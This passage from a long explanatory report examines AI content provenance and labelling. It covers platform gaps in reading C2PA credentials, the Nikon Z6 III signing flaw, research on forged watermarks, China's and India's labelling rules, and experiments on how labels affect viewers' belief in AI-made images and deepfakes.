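The exemption covers only the visible disclosure. The company whose tool made the video must still put a machine-readable mark in it, even if the video is for private use. A private user's deepfake can therefore legally reach a platform with a machine-readable mark but no visible notice. Only the platform can then show viewers that it is a deepfake. California will require large platforms to do so from January 2027.

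### How far the failures are technical

Platforms have given few specific reasons for the gaps. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record about Indicator's first audit, but on background they did not dispute its findings and described labelling as a work in progress. A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe and helped lead C2PA's development, said many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

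The critics think the platforms' priorities are the problem. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt the standard tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it". David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, concluded that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with technology companies, asked any company facing a real technical obstacle to name it so others could help.

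The upload results mostly support the critics. The platforms missed 18 of the 52 uploads with machine-readable signals, but in 15 of those 18 cases another of the four platforms labelled the same file. Kling's image was the only one that no platform labelled. Platforms may have identified some files with a classifier instead of by reading the mark, as the two labels on Luma's unmarked files suggest. Even so, a platform can hardly claim that detection is impossible when a competitor labelled the same file.

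According to IPTC's account of the March results, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, because it read Content Credentials but not ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both, but it missed Google's files because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification. Under the standard, a checking program has to support only one version and may report the origin of anything else as unknown. Engineers can fix this kind of compatibility problem by supporting another format.

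IPTC proposes that AI companies write both kinds of metadata, so that each platform finds the kind it reads. This would raise labelling rates quickly. But Young and colleagues warn that anyone can edit unsigned metadata, and say platforms should treat it differently from signed records. A platform could reasonably use an unsigned tag to add an AI label, as Instagram already does, but not accept one as proof that a photograph is real.

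Platforms also strip credentials partly by choice. Recompressing a file breaks its old credential for good technical reasons, but TikTok attaches a new one, which shows that a large platform can pass the information on.

AI-generated files are hard to identify when they arrive with no mark, either because they came from an open-weight model that doesn't add one or because somebody removed it. The platform then needs a forensic classifier, which will sometimes label genuine footage as AI. YouTube lets creators remove labels that its internal system applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This limits the damage from false labels, though it also lets a dishonest creator remove a correct one.

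Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes in the risk searches were hard cases of this kind. The platforms could find out by counting how many such files had a readable signal when they were uploaded. The EU's public database of moderation decisions does not help, because it cannot be filtered for labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only Instagram's entries allowed a meaningful breakdown for synthetic media, and 99.97% of those entries were for posts that Instagram had removed or demoted.

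## Cameras and forged marks: when a valid mark misleads

Platforms lose or ignore many marks, but even a mark that stays intact and passes every check can mislead people about where a file came from. The best-documented case involves a camera designed partly for news photographers.

### The Nikon Z6 III

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photographs. Nikon aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators whose work has to be trusted. Eight days later the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

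The flaw was in the multiple exposure mode, which merges two frames into one photograph. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains that one of the frames could be a file already on the memory card. Horshack used a file from a second Z6 III with no signing function as one frame and took the other with the lens cap on. The camera merged the two and signed the result, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking site accepted it.

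That first picture was a photograph of a screen. Within weeks, Horshack got the camera to sign a digital copy of an image made with Google's Gemini, showing a pug flying a passenger jet. The image came out in two tones, which Horshack blamed on a crude colour conversion rather than a limit of the method, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing a certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that cameras that already had one could keep signing pictures until their owners connected them to Nikon's cloud service. Later in September, Nikon told registered users that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that their pictures' credentials "cannot be used as proof of provenance". Horshack thought Nikon had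 done all it could. However, invalidating the certificates cancelled the credentials of genuine photographs as well as forgeries.

The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026), and it does not appear to have resumed since.

### What a signature proves

The signature on the pug picture correctly showed that the key in Horshack's camera had signed the file and that nobody had altered the protected parts since. Nobody had stolen Nikon's key or broken the cryptography. But a viewer who reads "signed by a Nikon camera" will probably conclude that the camera photographed a real scene. That follows only if the camera's software signs nothing except what its own sensor has just captured.

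Even a camera without this flaw will sign a sharp photograph of a screen. Sony's Camera Authenticity Solution tries to prevent this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video. Such a check cannot detect a staged scene or a false caption.

Young and colleagues argue that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to do the signing in a protected part of the hardware. This would make it much harder to copy the key or take control of the signing program. It would not have been enough in Nikon's case, because the signing program worked but the camera gave it the wrong picture. They acknowledge that a secure design also has to protect the signing component's input. They consider this fairly manageable on phones, because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has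 removed the system's restrictions, but especially hard on PCs.

### Certificates, trust lists and revocation

A certificate is a signed statement from a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. Heise online's *Photo news* points out that web browsers use the same system when they show a padlock beside an address. To check a photograph, software verifies the signature with the camera's public key, verifies the camera's certificate with the authority's key, and then looks for the authority on a trust list.

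C2PA decides who belongs on its official list through a conformance programme, launched in 2025, for signing products, checking tools and certificate authorities. Since version 2.3 of the specification, published in January 2026, certificates have indicated a security level, so a platform can distinguish a signature made in a secure data centre from one made on a poorly protected device. When Young and colleagues wrote, C2PA had not decided how platforms should show that difference to viewers.

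If a key leaks or a device is faulty, the authority can revoke the certificate. This works only if the verification software checks for revocation, which the available tools did not do by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his forgeries failed verification. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates Nikon's revocation to November 2025 and found that, months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on an AI image as valid. Another approved tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation.

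C2PA made checking for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. Under the one method it allows, the software asks the authority about a single certificate, which can reveal that somebody is examining a picture from that source. The study recommends a method that the specification forbids, in which the software downloads the whole list of revoked certificates and searches it locally, so the authority doesn't learn which picture prompted the search. The list could grow long if every camera had its own certificate, but this seems a smaller problem than accepting keys that their owners have revoked.

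### Objections to the specification

Most of the study's researchers are from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One is from the US National Security Agency, and another is Neal Krawetz of Hacker Factor. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several checking tools and an early version of the conformance programme. They also did the first formal analysis of the core protocols, which uses mathematics to search for ways an attacker could defeat a security goal. They found problems with both goals that C2PA claims to meet, and with three more that they consider essential.

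| Security goal | Does C2PA claim it? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Detect changes to the signed record | Yes | Tools may accept a revoked key |
| Detect changes to the protected parts of the file | Yes | Tools may accept a revoked key |
| Signer and checker agree on the time of signing | No | Someone can replace the timestamp unnoticed |
| Approved tools agree with each other | No | The same picture can be valid in one and invalid in another |
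| Detect changes to any part of the file | No | Someone can change details that the hash leaves out |

C2PA fails on the first two goals only if an attacker has a compromised key. Without one, an attacker still cannot alter a signed record unnoticed. C2PA never promised to meet the other three goals, but most people who look at a credential would assume it meets them.

Someone can replace a picture's timestamp because the signature protects the picture and the timestamp covers the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Young and colleagues warn that people can change the date in ordinary metadata to pass off an old disaster as a current one. They recommend secure metadata as the remedy, but it protects dates less well than they suggest because the timestamp can be replaced.

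To demonstrate the last problem, the researchers changed the location stored with a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. An approved tool accepted the file and displayed the false location. Google leaves the location out of the hash so that people can delete it for privacy. The study proposes additional signatures to allow such deletions safely.

Credentials can also expire. A picture from a pilot program by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the checks in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a credential that expires sooner is of little use for those records.

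The study's most serious criticism of the conformance programme is that certification depends largely on companies' own reports, without anyone examining how the product works. The contradictory verdicts on the Nikon image are direct evidence against the claim in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the programme ensures implementations "behave consistently and predictably".

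C2PA did not respond to the study in any announcement it published up to the end of July 2026. In February, before the study appeared, the coalition had said that version 2.3 improved data validation and tamper detection. The researchers agree that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of their suggestions, but say that version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of their concerns. They advise against relying on Content Credentials for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence for now. That seems right when a credential is the only evidence, although the revocation problem has a fairly simple remedy.

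### Forged watermarks

A detector can find a watermark but cannot show who put it there, because a watermark has no certificate. Susser and colleagues observe that a traditional watermark, which proves that something is authentic, should be hard to forge, whereas an AI watermark should be hard to remove. But once people use an AI watermark as evidence against a writer or a photograph, it also needs to be hard to forge.

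In 2025 Andreas Müller and colleagues forged watermarks of the type Tree-Ring uses, which developers hide in the noise an image generator starts from. They needed only one marked picture and an unrelated image model to put the mark on a real photograph. The result does not directly apply to SynthID, which Google adds to finished pictures.

Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev showed in 2024 that they could learn a text watermark's pattern by collecting a model's responses. They could forge or remove several green-list watermarks for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

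A forger does not need to know the whole pattern. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, a forger who deliberately uses a green word at one position in five, and otherwise writes normally, produces text that is 60% green (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), which is enough to pass the 1% threshold at 200 tokens. The detector's false-positive rate does not protect against this, because it covers only matches that arise by chance.

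The easiest forgery exploits the watermark's robustness to editing. Suppose a genuine 400-token reply from a chatbot scores z = 4.0, and someone changes ten words so that it insults a politician. If the watermark's choice of each token depends on the previous token, the edit disturbs about 20 choices and lowers the score only to about 3.8. The detector still finds the company's mark, although the company's model did not generate the insult.

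Few people accused of using AI are likely to be victims of a forger. A student's work is far more likely to carry a mark because a chatbot polished it. But if forgery is cheap, a student who did cheat can also blame a forger, and the university cannot test the claim. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues have reported that learned forgeries leave statistical traces, but only someone with the secret key, normally the AI company, can look for them.

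An attacker may not need to forge a watermark to discredit a genuine photograph, because a trivial AI edit can add a real one. Young and colleagues say that people increasingly use detection results to dismiss authentic content. They recommend that checking sites show where the edit occurred, with a thumbnail of the original. They also consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against a claim that it is fake. However, the photographer must have signed the file, and few cameras support this.

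### When the record and the watermark disagree

A file can carry a valid signed record and a watermark that point to different origins. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced such files without breaking any cryptography. They generated 500 images with the open model Stable Diffusion XL and added Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta. They then signed the images with a record stating either that an AI model had created the picture or only that a photo editor had edited it.

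The researchers submitted an image to the Content Credentials Verify site, which showed it as AI-generated with the first record and as human-edited with the second. The site did not look for the watermark. It did warn that it could not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. A commercial certificate would remove that warning.

The second record omits the picture's origin but does not deny it. C2PA does not require a signer to say that AI was involved, so an editing program with no information about a picture's history could produce the same record without anyone intending to deceive.

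Nemecek and colleagues then tested a simple audit, which reads both marks and flags any file that has an AI watermark but a valid record that doesn't mention AI. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped by 10% or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score mainly shows that the Pixel Seal watermark survived these mild treatments. At least 90% of its 256 bits were readable in every image, and the test required 75%. The researchers did not test real photographs with signed records, forged watermarks or platforms' own systems. If the watermark had failed, the audit would have had nothing to compare the misleading record with.

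The audit detects a conflict but does not determine which mark to believe. Young and colleagues give priority to the signature. In their procedure, a checker that finds a valid record with a matching hash does not need to look for a watermark, so it would miss the conflict. They aim to confirm that a file is the one somebody signed, and the signature should take priority for that purpose. Judging whether AI made the picture also requires considering who signed the record and what they claimed in it.

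Suppose 100,000 image files have valid editing-program records that do not mention AI, and 2,000 of them are AI images. If the watermark survives in 90% of the AI images and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 unmarked images, it will flag 1,800 AI images and 98 others. About 95% of the flagged images are then AI images, so a detected watermark should normally outweigh a record that does not mention AI.

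Suppose 100,000 files have valid records of capture from trusted cameras, and only ten are AI images that someone tricked a camera into signing. The detector finds nine of them and wrongly flags about 100 real photographs, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A stricter detector would avoid most of these chance errors, but it could still flag real photographs with forged watermarks or small AI edits. When the two marks conflict, a platform should show the conflict rather than automatically trust one of them, and a journalist should ask for the original file and the frames taken before and after it.

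Nemecek and colleagues suggest that signing programs could check for an existing watermark before issuing a record. This would catch many honest omissions. But an editing program would need access to every AI company's detector, and a widely distributed detector also helps people who want to remove or forge the mark.

### Duties on camera makers

California will require new cameras, phones and voice recorders to embed a record by default from 2028. A regulator can easily check this by taking a photograph and reading the file, but a camera with Nikon's flaw could pass because the record would be present and correctly formatted. The law would be more useful if it also required manufacturers to fix known flaws and revoke the affected certificates, and platforms to check for revocation.

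Making the record a legal default has one clear advantage over leaving it to the market, which is that it would reach people who would never pay for verification but may one day photograph something important. Brecher reports in *Sony-Kameras können jetzt Echtheit von Fotos verifizieren* that Sony sells its verification service as two paid subscriptions, and only for selected cameras.

Camera credentials would still leave out every photograph from an older device, and the case for suspecting pictures without one depends on how many cameras add them. Suppose a site receives 900 genuine photographs and 100 AI images, and only the genuine ones can have a camera credential. If 30% of the genuine photographs have one, 730 pictures have none, and 630 of these (86%) are genuine, so it would be absurd to treat them all as suspect. If 95% have one, only 145 pictures lack a credential, and 45 of these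 (31%) are genuine. Suspicion is then statistically reasonable, but it would still fall wrongly on the people who took those 45 photographs.

People whose videos carry no provenance record may have old phones, or may have removed the record because it could identify them. Young and colleagues raise the case of citizens who film human rights abuses without formal provenance tools, and want secure signing to work offline and on widely available devices. Until it does, a government accused of such abuses could cite the missing credential as a reason to doubt the video.

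## China and India: labels enforced through platforms

The EU's AI Act puts its marking duty on the companies that supply generators, not on the platforms that carry their output. China and India also put duties on platforms, which must check content for signs of AI generation, ask users to declare AI-generated content and show viewers a notice. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and India's on 20 February 2026, both before the EU's.

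The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Chinese rules, usually called the Measures, which set out who must do what. An English translation titles them *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a mandatory national standard numbered GB 45438-2025, specifies how the labels must look and what the file must contain.

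### Labels people can see or hear

The Measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. A service must add a visible or audible label if its output could confuse or mislead the public. That condition excludes little, because the standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, and image, music and video generators.

A written label has to combine "AI", or the Chinese for it, with the word for "generated" or "synthesised". For text, a small corner mark reading "AI" is enough. In a picture, the words must sit at an edge or corner and be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shortest side, or 54 pixels in a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the label for at least two seconds at the start. An audio file can carry either a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long short-short, Morse code for "AI". Software could easily recognise the rhythm,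 but listeners who haven't learned its meaning won't know that it marks AI content.

An official could check most of these requirements by measuring a label's size and how long it appears, which isn't possible with the EU's four criteria. But the labels are easy to lose. Cropping 6% or 7% from the bottom of a square picture can remove one, and a clip that starts three seconds into a video may not include one. The Measures also call for a notice beside the video player, but the notice isn't copied with the video.

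### The record in the file

Providers must also add a hidden label to the file's metadata, in a field whose name contains "AIGC" (AI-generated content). The field records whether AI made the content, the provider's name or code, and the provider's number for the file. Two more entries identify the platform that distributes the file and give that platform's number for it. Companies may use the last two entries, which are spare, for security information.

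That security information is optional, so the label is ordinary, unsigned metadata. The standard's example of protection is a string of 40 hexadecimal characters, the length of a plain hash. If the hash doesn't use a secret key, anyone who changes the label can compute a new hash. Maliciously forging a label is illegal, but it takes little time or skill. Someone could use a metadata editor to add an AIGC field to a real news photograph, and a platform that followed the Measures would tell its users that the photograph was AI-generated.

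The standard also allows only one such record per file, and the AIGC field can name only one maker and one distributor. Content Credentials can keep a picture's earlier records as the picture passes from program to program.

Watermarks are voluntary in China. An official said in the questions and answers accompanying the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) that hidden marks in text and watermarks in media files were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs. The regulator therefore chose methods that were cheap to apply. This is a reasonable choice for text, since Souverain found no text watermark that met all of the EU's criteria. It is harder to defend for images, because a good image watermark survives a screenshot and a light crop, which together remove both of the labels China requires.

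### Confirmed, possible and suspected

Platforms must check each file's metadata and then choose one of three notices. The standard assigns each category a value, which the platform writes into the file.

| What the platform finds | What it tells viewers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly identifies the content as AI-made | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
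| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

Oddly, a user's declaration that content is AI-generated leads to a weaker notice than metadata that anybody can edit. Still, the three wordings give viewers some idea of how strong the evidence is, which neither the EU's rules nor California's require of platforms. The Measures do not specify how thoroughly platforms must check for traces of AI, so a platform that runs a weak classifier, or none, may well comply.

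Writing the value into the file turns one platform's guess into a machine-readable mark, which can mislead other platforms. If a classifier wrongly suspects a real photograph, the platform writes a 3 into it, and anyone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere passes on that AIGC record. The Measures do not specify how the next platform should treat a 3 that is already in the file. It might repeat "suspected", or it might carelessly treat any AIGC record as confirmation. The photographer would then have two labels to dispute, and the Measures provide no procedure for disputing either.

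### What users may do

Anyone who posts AI-made content on a Chinese platform must declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the EU, China does not exempt private individuals, so the duty also covers someone who made a picture at home with an open-weight model, though compliance in that case depends on their honesty.

A user can ask a provider for output without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement states that the user is responsible for labelling the content. It must also record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. An advertising agency, for example, can get a picture without the visible label, but must declare that it is AI-generated and add a label before publishing it. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata stays in the file.

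The Measures forbid anyone to "maliciously delete, tamper with, forge, or conceal" the labels, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The word "maliciously" protects people who lose the metadata by taking a screenshot, and probably researchers who test the marks. The Measures set no penalties of their own, so existing laws apply to violations.

### India's rules

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) changed the country's platform rules with ten days' notice, whereas China had given companies about six months. The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* cover realistic audio, images and video that people could mistake for a real person or event. They do not cover text or obvious cartoons. They also exempt routine editing, translation and the good-faith preparation of documents or teaching materials,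 if these do not distort the content or create a false record.

The amendment binds "intermediaries", meaning services that carry or host other people's information. An intermediary whose tools can make or spread synthetic media must use technical measures to block the unlawful kind, including sexual images made without consent, forged documents, and false portrayals of real people or events that are likely to deceive. Other synthetic media must carry a prominent label or, for audio, a spoken notice at the start. The rules leave open whether a fake speech by a politician is lawful if it is labelled as fake.

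The file must also carry "permanent metadata" or another provenance mechanism, "to the extent technically feasible", with a unique identifier for the system that made it. No metadata is permanent, since a screenshot doesn't preserve it, and the feasibility condition seems to allow for this. But the next clause, which bars intermediaries from enabling the removal of the label or the metadata, has no such condition. Read literally, it could prohibit an app from offering a crop tool, because cropping can remove a label. It also makes no exception for the unlabelled copies that China allows.

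NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* repeated the promise of permanent metadata but left out the condition. It described the metadata as "baked into the code of the file" and compared it to DNA. A reader who believes this may conclude that a video without the mark is real.

WITNESS's *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* welcomes some changes from the 2025 draft, which would have required the label to cover 10% of the content. Its main technical objection is that the final rules name no common metadata standard and do not require signatures, so each company can invent a format that nobody else reads. It also points out that the identifier shows which platform's system a file came from but not what the AI did to it. A human rights group that subtitles its footage with an AI tool could therefore get the same mark as someone who fabricated the footage.

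It isn't settled whether India's rules bind the companies that make generators. In July the government told parliament that whether a chatbot or other generative service counts as an intermediary depends on what it does, the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The main sanction in the rules is the loss of safe harbour, the legal protection that spares platforms liability for what their users post. Losing it is a serious threat to Instagram, but may matter little to a company whose own model produced the picture, because that company may never have had the protection.

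### Checking a user's declaration

India places a further duty on large social media platforms, for which the threshold is five million users, according to the exam-coaching company Vajiram & Ravi. Before publishing an upload, these platforms must ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to verify the answer, and label the content if either step confirms that it is. An explanatory note limits this duty to "reasonable and proportionate" measures, but also requires platforms to ensure that nothing synthetic appears without a declaration or label, which no platform can do.

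If the file arrives with a readable mark, checking the answer is simple. Otherwise the platform can only run a forensic classifier.

The best recent figures on detecting AI output are for text, which China's labelling rules cover but India's do not. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial classifiers on 495 passages by well-known authors, written before ChatGPT existed, and on passages by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half the AI passages were responses to a plain request, such as one for a short story about a lost dog. For the other half, the model read five samples of an author's work and imitated the style.

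| Classifier | Human passages flagged | Plain AI passages missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 (4%) | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

These tools are much better than their reputation. But pasting in five samples takes no expertise, and it let 24% to 29% of the scientific imitations go undetected, depending on the classifier. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing. Each passage was about 500 words long, and a typical social media post is far shorter, so platforms should expect worse results. With zero errors in 495 passages, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 wrong flags per million human posts.

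The evidence is rougher for pictures, sound and video, which India regulates. For *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, New York Times reporters ran more than 1,000 scans through over a dozen tools early in 2026. Many tools caught a simple ChatGPT portrait of two people laughing, but more struggled with an image of an invented seaside port. Few could analyse video, and those had mixed results. Fake audio was easier to detect, and two tools recognised it even after heavy alteration. The tools did better on real images than on fakes, so in this test missed fakes were more common than false alarms.

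Most of them also missed AI edits to real photographs, including an altered picture of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. This is a serious problem for India's rule, because a small change to a real photograph is one of the most effective ways to misrepresent someone. The image classifiers that Young and colleagues describe also fall well short of what platforms would need to meet a legal duty to verify.

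The share of flags that are wrong depends on how rare undeclared fakes are. Suppose a platform receives a million unmarked uploads in a day that users declare to be real, and 30,000 of them are synthetic. A classifier that catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real uploads would find 24,000 fakes, miss 6,000, and flag 9,700 genuine files. About 29% of its flags would be wrong. At a false-positive rate of 4%, it would flag 38,800 genuine files, and most of its flags would be wrong.

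China's system would label those genuine files as suspected of being AI-made. India's rules have only one notice, which labels the content as synthetic. China's wording is better when the only evidence is a classifier's result.

### Short deadlines

The Indian amendment also shortened the deadlines for platforms to act on orders and complaints. The complaint descriptions below follow the summary of the rules on Vikaspedia, a government information portal.

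| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to any unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. Officials can base a notice on any Indian law, including those on public order, according to the broadcaster DW. The platform has little to decide in these cases. It needs more judgement under the two-hour limit, because a complaint may come from a woman whose face someone has put into a sexual video, or from a politician who dislikes a genuine recording and calls it a deepfake.

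A platform that wants to avoid trouble will usually remove the item. Let *p* be the chance that it is unlawful, *L* the cost to the platform of wrongly leaving it up, and *R* the cost of wrongly taking it down. Removal is cheaper whenever

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

If losing legal protection would be 99 times as bad for a platform as annoying one user, the platform is better off removing anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. The amendment also reduces the harm to a platform from removing lawful content, because it guarantees that removals under the rules will not end its safe harbour. Platforms have a similar reason to label anything doubtful, since a wrong label does them almost no harm.

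WITNESS accepts short deadlines for child abuse material and intimate images, where every view adds to the harm. It objects that a defamation claim gets the same three hours, with no notice to the person who posted the item and no appeal. The amendment also lets a platform disclose a user's identity, "in accordance with applicable law", to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one, without first telling the user.

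One of these gaps has narrowed a little. On 2 December 2026 MeitY advised platforms to share government takedown notices with the users they affect, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advice is not binding, and it does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate power in India's IT Act. A draft rule would make platforms follow the ministry's advisories or risk legal action, and in August the ministry was considering bringing it into force separately from its other proposed changes, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The rule would give force to the advice about notifying users, but also to requests such as the ministry's in October that platforms act quickly on misleading content during protests.

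### Why regulate platforms at all

Despite these problems, there is a good case for making platforms responsible. A platform is the last step before the viewer, so one duty covers files from every generator, including foreign ones and models that people run at home. A regulator can also supervise a few dozen large platforms much more easily than thousands of small app makers. China requires app stores to ask whether an app generates content and to check its labelling documents before listing it, which puts pressure on small companies that a regulator would struggle to find individually.

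A single metadata format also helps enforcement. Western platforms left content with readable marks unlabelled partly because they looked for different kinds of metadata. In China, a platform needs only one short program to find the AIGC field, and it cannot excuse a missing label by saying it supports a different standard. India lacks this advantage because it left the format open.

The benefit is weaker for images generated outside China. An image from ChatGPT, for example, normally carries Content Credentials but no AIGC field. The Measures define hidden labels broadly enough to include Content Credentials, but the standard describes only the AIGC format. A Chinese platform that read only that format would ignore the cryptographically signed Content Credentials and have to rely on the user or a classifier to identify the image as AI-generated.

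### What has changed so far

In April 2026, two months after India's rules took effect, MeitY proposed stricter labels because platforms' compliance had been unsatisfactory, according to Vision IAS's *Govt to tighten AI labelling rules for social media over 'unsatisfactory compliance'* (2026), a summary for civil service candidates. A ministry has reason to present its new rules as a success, so the admission deserves some weight, though it doesn't show how much content went unlabelled. Under the proposal, the label would have to stay visible for the whole length of a video. The news site ThePrint notes that a disclosure in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. This would be stricter than China's two-second requirement, and clips cut from a labelled video would still carry the label.

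An official statement in August cited the shorter deadlines, the detection tools Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, and SAHYOG, a portal authorities use to send removal notices (IANS, *India Tightens Deepfake Rules*, 2026). Unlabelled fakes could increase even with heavy use of all these enforcement measures.

Court cases are no better as a measure. Managing IP's *Regulating synthetically generated information* describes a flurry of cases in the Delhi and Bombay High Courts over AI impersonations of well-known people. These cases show that the harm is real and that victims with lawyers can get a hearing. But they date from the year before the rules, and they are more about the use of someone's face or voice than about missing labels.

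Removal counts, which enforcement campaigns usually produce, can mislead in the same way. Suppose users post one million unlabelled fakes in one quarter and two million in the next, and platforms delete 50,000 and then 100,000. The number left online doubles from 950,000 to 1.9 million, although the rising removal count looks like progress. Only the share of AI content that carries a label would show whether the rules work, and neither the Measures nor the Indian amendment requires platforms to publish it. WITNESS had asked India for public reports on removals and errors, without success.

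Outsiders could measure that share by repeating the upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran on Western platforms. China's regulator could get evidence sooner, because platforms there already write a 1, 2 or 3 into every file they label. If the share of 3s rose while the share of 1s fell, and platforms had not changed their classifiers, the most likely explanation would be that more users were stripping the metadata before posting.

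## What labels and missing labels do to viewers

A label helps only if viewers notice it, understand it and draw sensible conclusions about both the labelled post and the unlabelled posts around it. Researchers have tested this mostly with survey experiments, in which they show people imitation social media posts and ask what they believe. Most of the data below date from 2022 to 2025, before the EU's duties began.

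### Noticing and understanding a label

People say they want labels. In a 2025 Ipsos survey, 79% of respondents in 30 countries agreed that companies using AI should have to disclose it, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed labelled posts to people in the US and the EU and asked whether they wanted such labels on real platforms. About 76% said yes and 14% said no.

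The same researchers held focus groups with 18 people in the winter of 2024–25. For most participants, labels had not been a significant part of their time online, and some had never heard of them. Many still liked the idea, especially as protection for older relatives.

People who see a label generally understand that AI was involved. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs in 2025, and every one led participants to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, though participants trusted some designs more than others. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, more detailed labels seemed more transparent and did not change engagement.

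Viewers have trouble judging a picture's accuracy separately from its origin. In a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues, people who saw provenance indicators like those of Content Credentials confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the picture.

### False claims with AI-made pictures

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments run in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw it without a label and others with one of several warnings. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

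Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A drop of 0.25 moves an average viewer to about the 40th percentile of people who saw no label. In the October experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14, compared with 0.27 for a label that described the content as manipulated. In the December experiment, a label with the warning that the image was AI-generated and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34. Platforms cannot apply that wording automatically because no mark can be used to tell whether a claim is true.

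Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured the benefit with a more realistic mixture of posts. In April 2025 they showed 1,354 people 24 posts. Half had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. Participants answered yes or no to a question about each claim, such as whether a mob had stormed a hospital. They wrongly believed 17.9% of the false claims with AI-made images when the images had no labels, and 15.1% when they did. Labels therefore reduced these errors by about a sixth but left most of them in place.

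Deepfakes keep much of their influence even when viewers get a blunt warning. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made videos of fictional people confessing to wrongdoing. One experiment, with 275 Americans, used a video in which a local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. Some participants saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor reading the same script. The table shows how many judged the official guilty and gave the video as a reason.

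| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% among people who saw a version in which noise drowned out the confession, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. Some participants did not believe the warning, but that explains only part of the remaining effect. Across three experiments, 45% to 54% of those who saw a warning and accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to find the person guilty.

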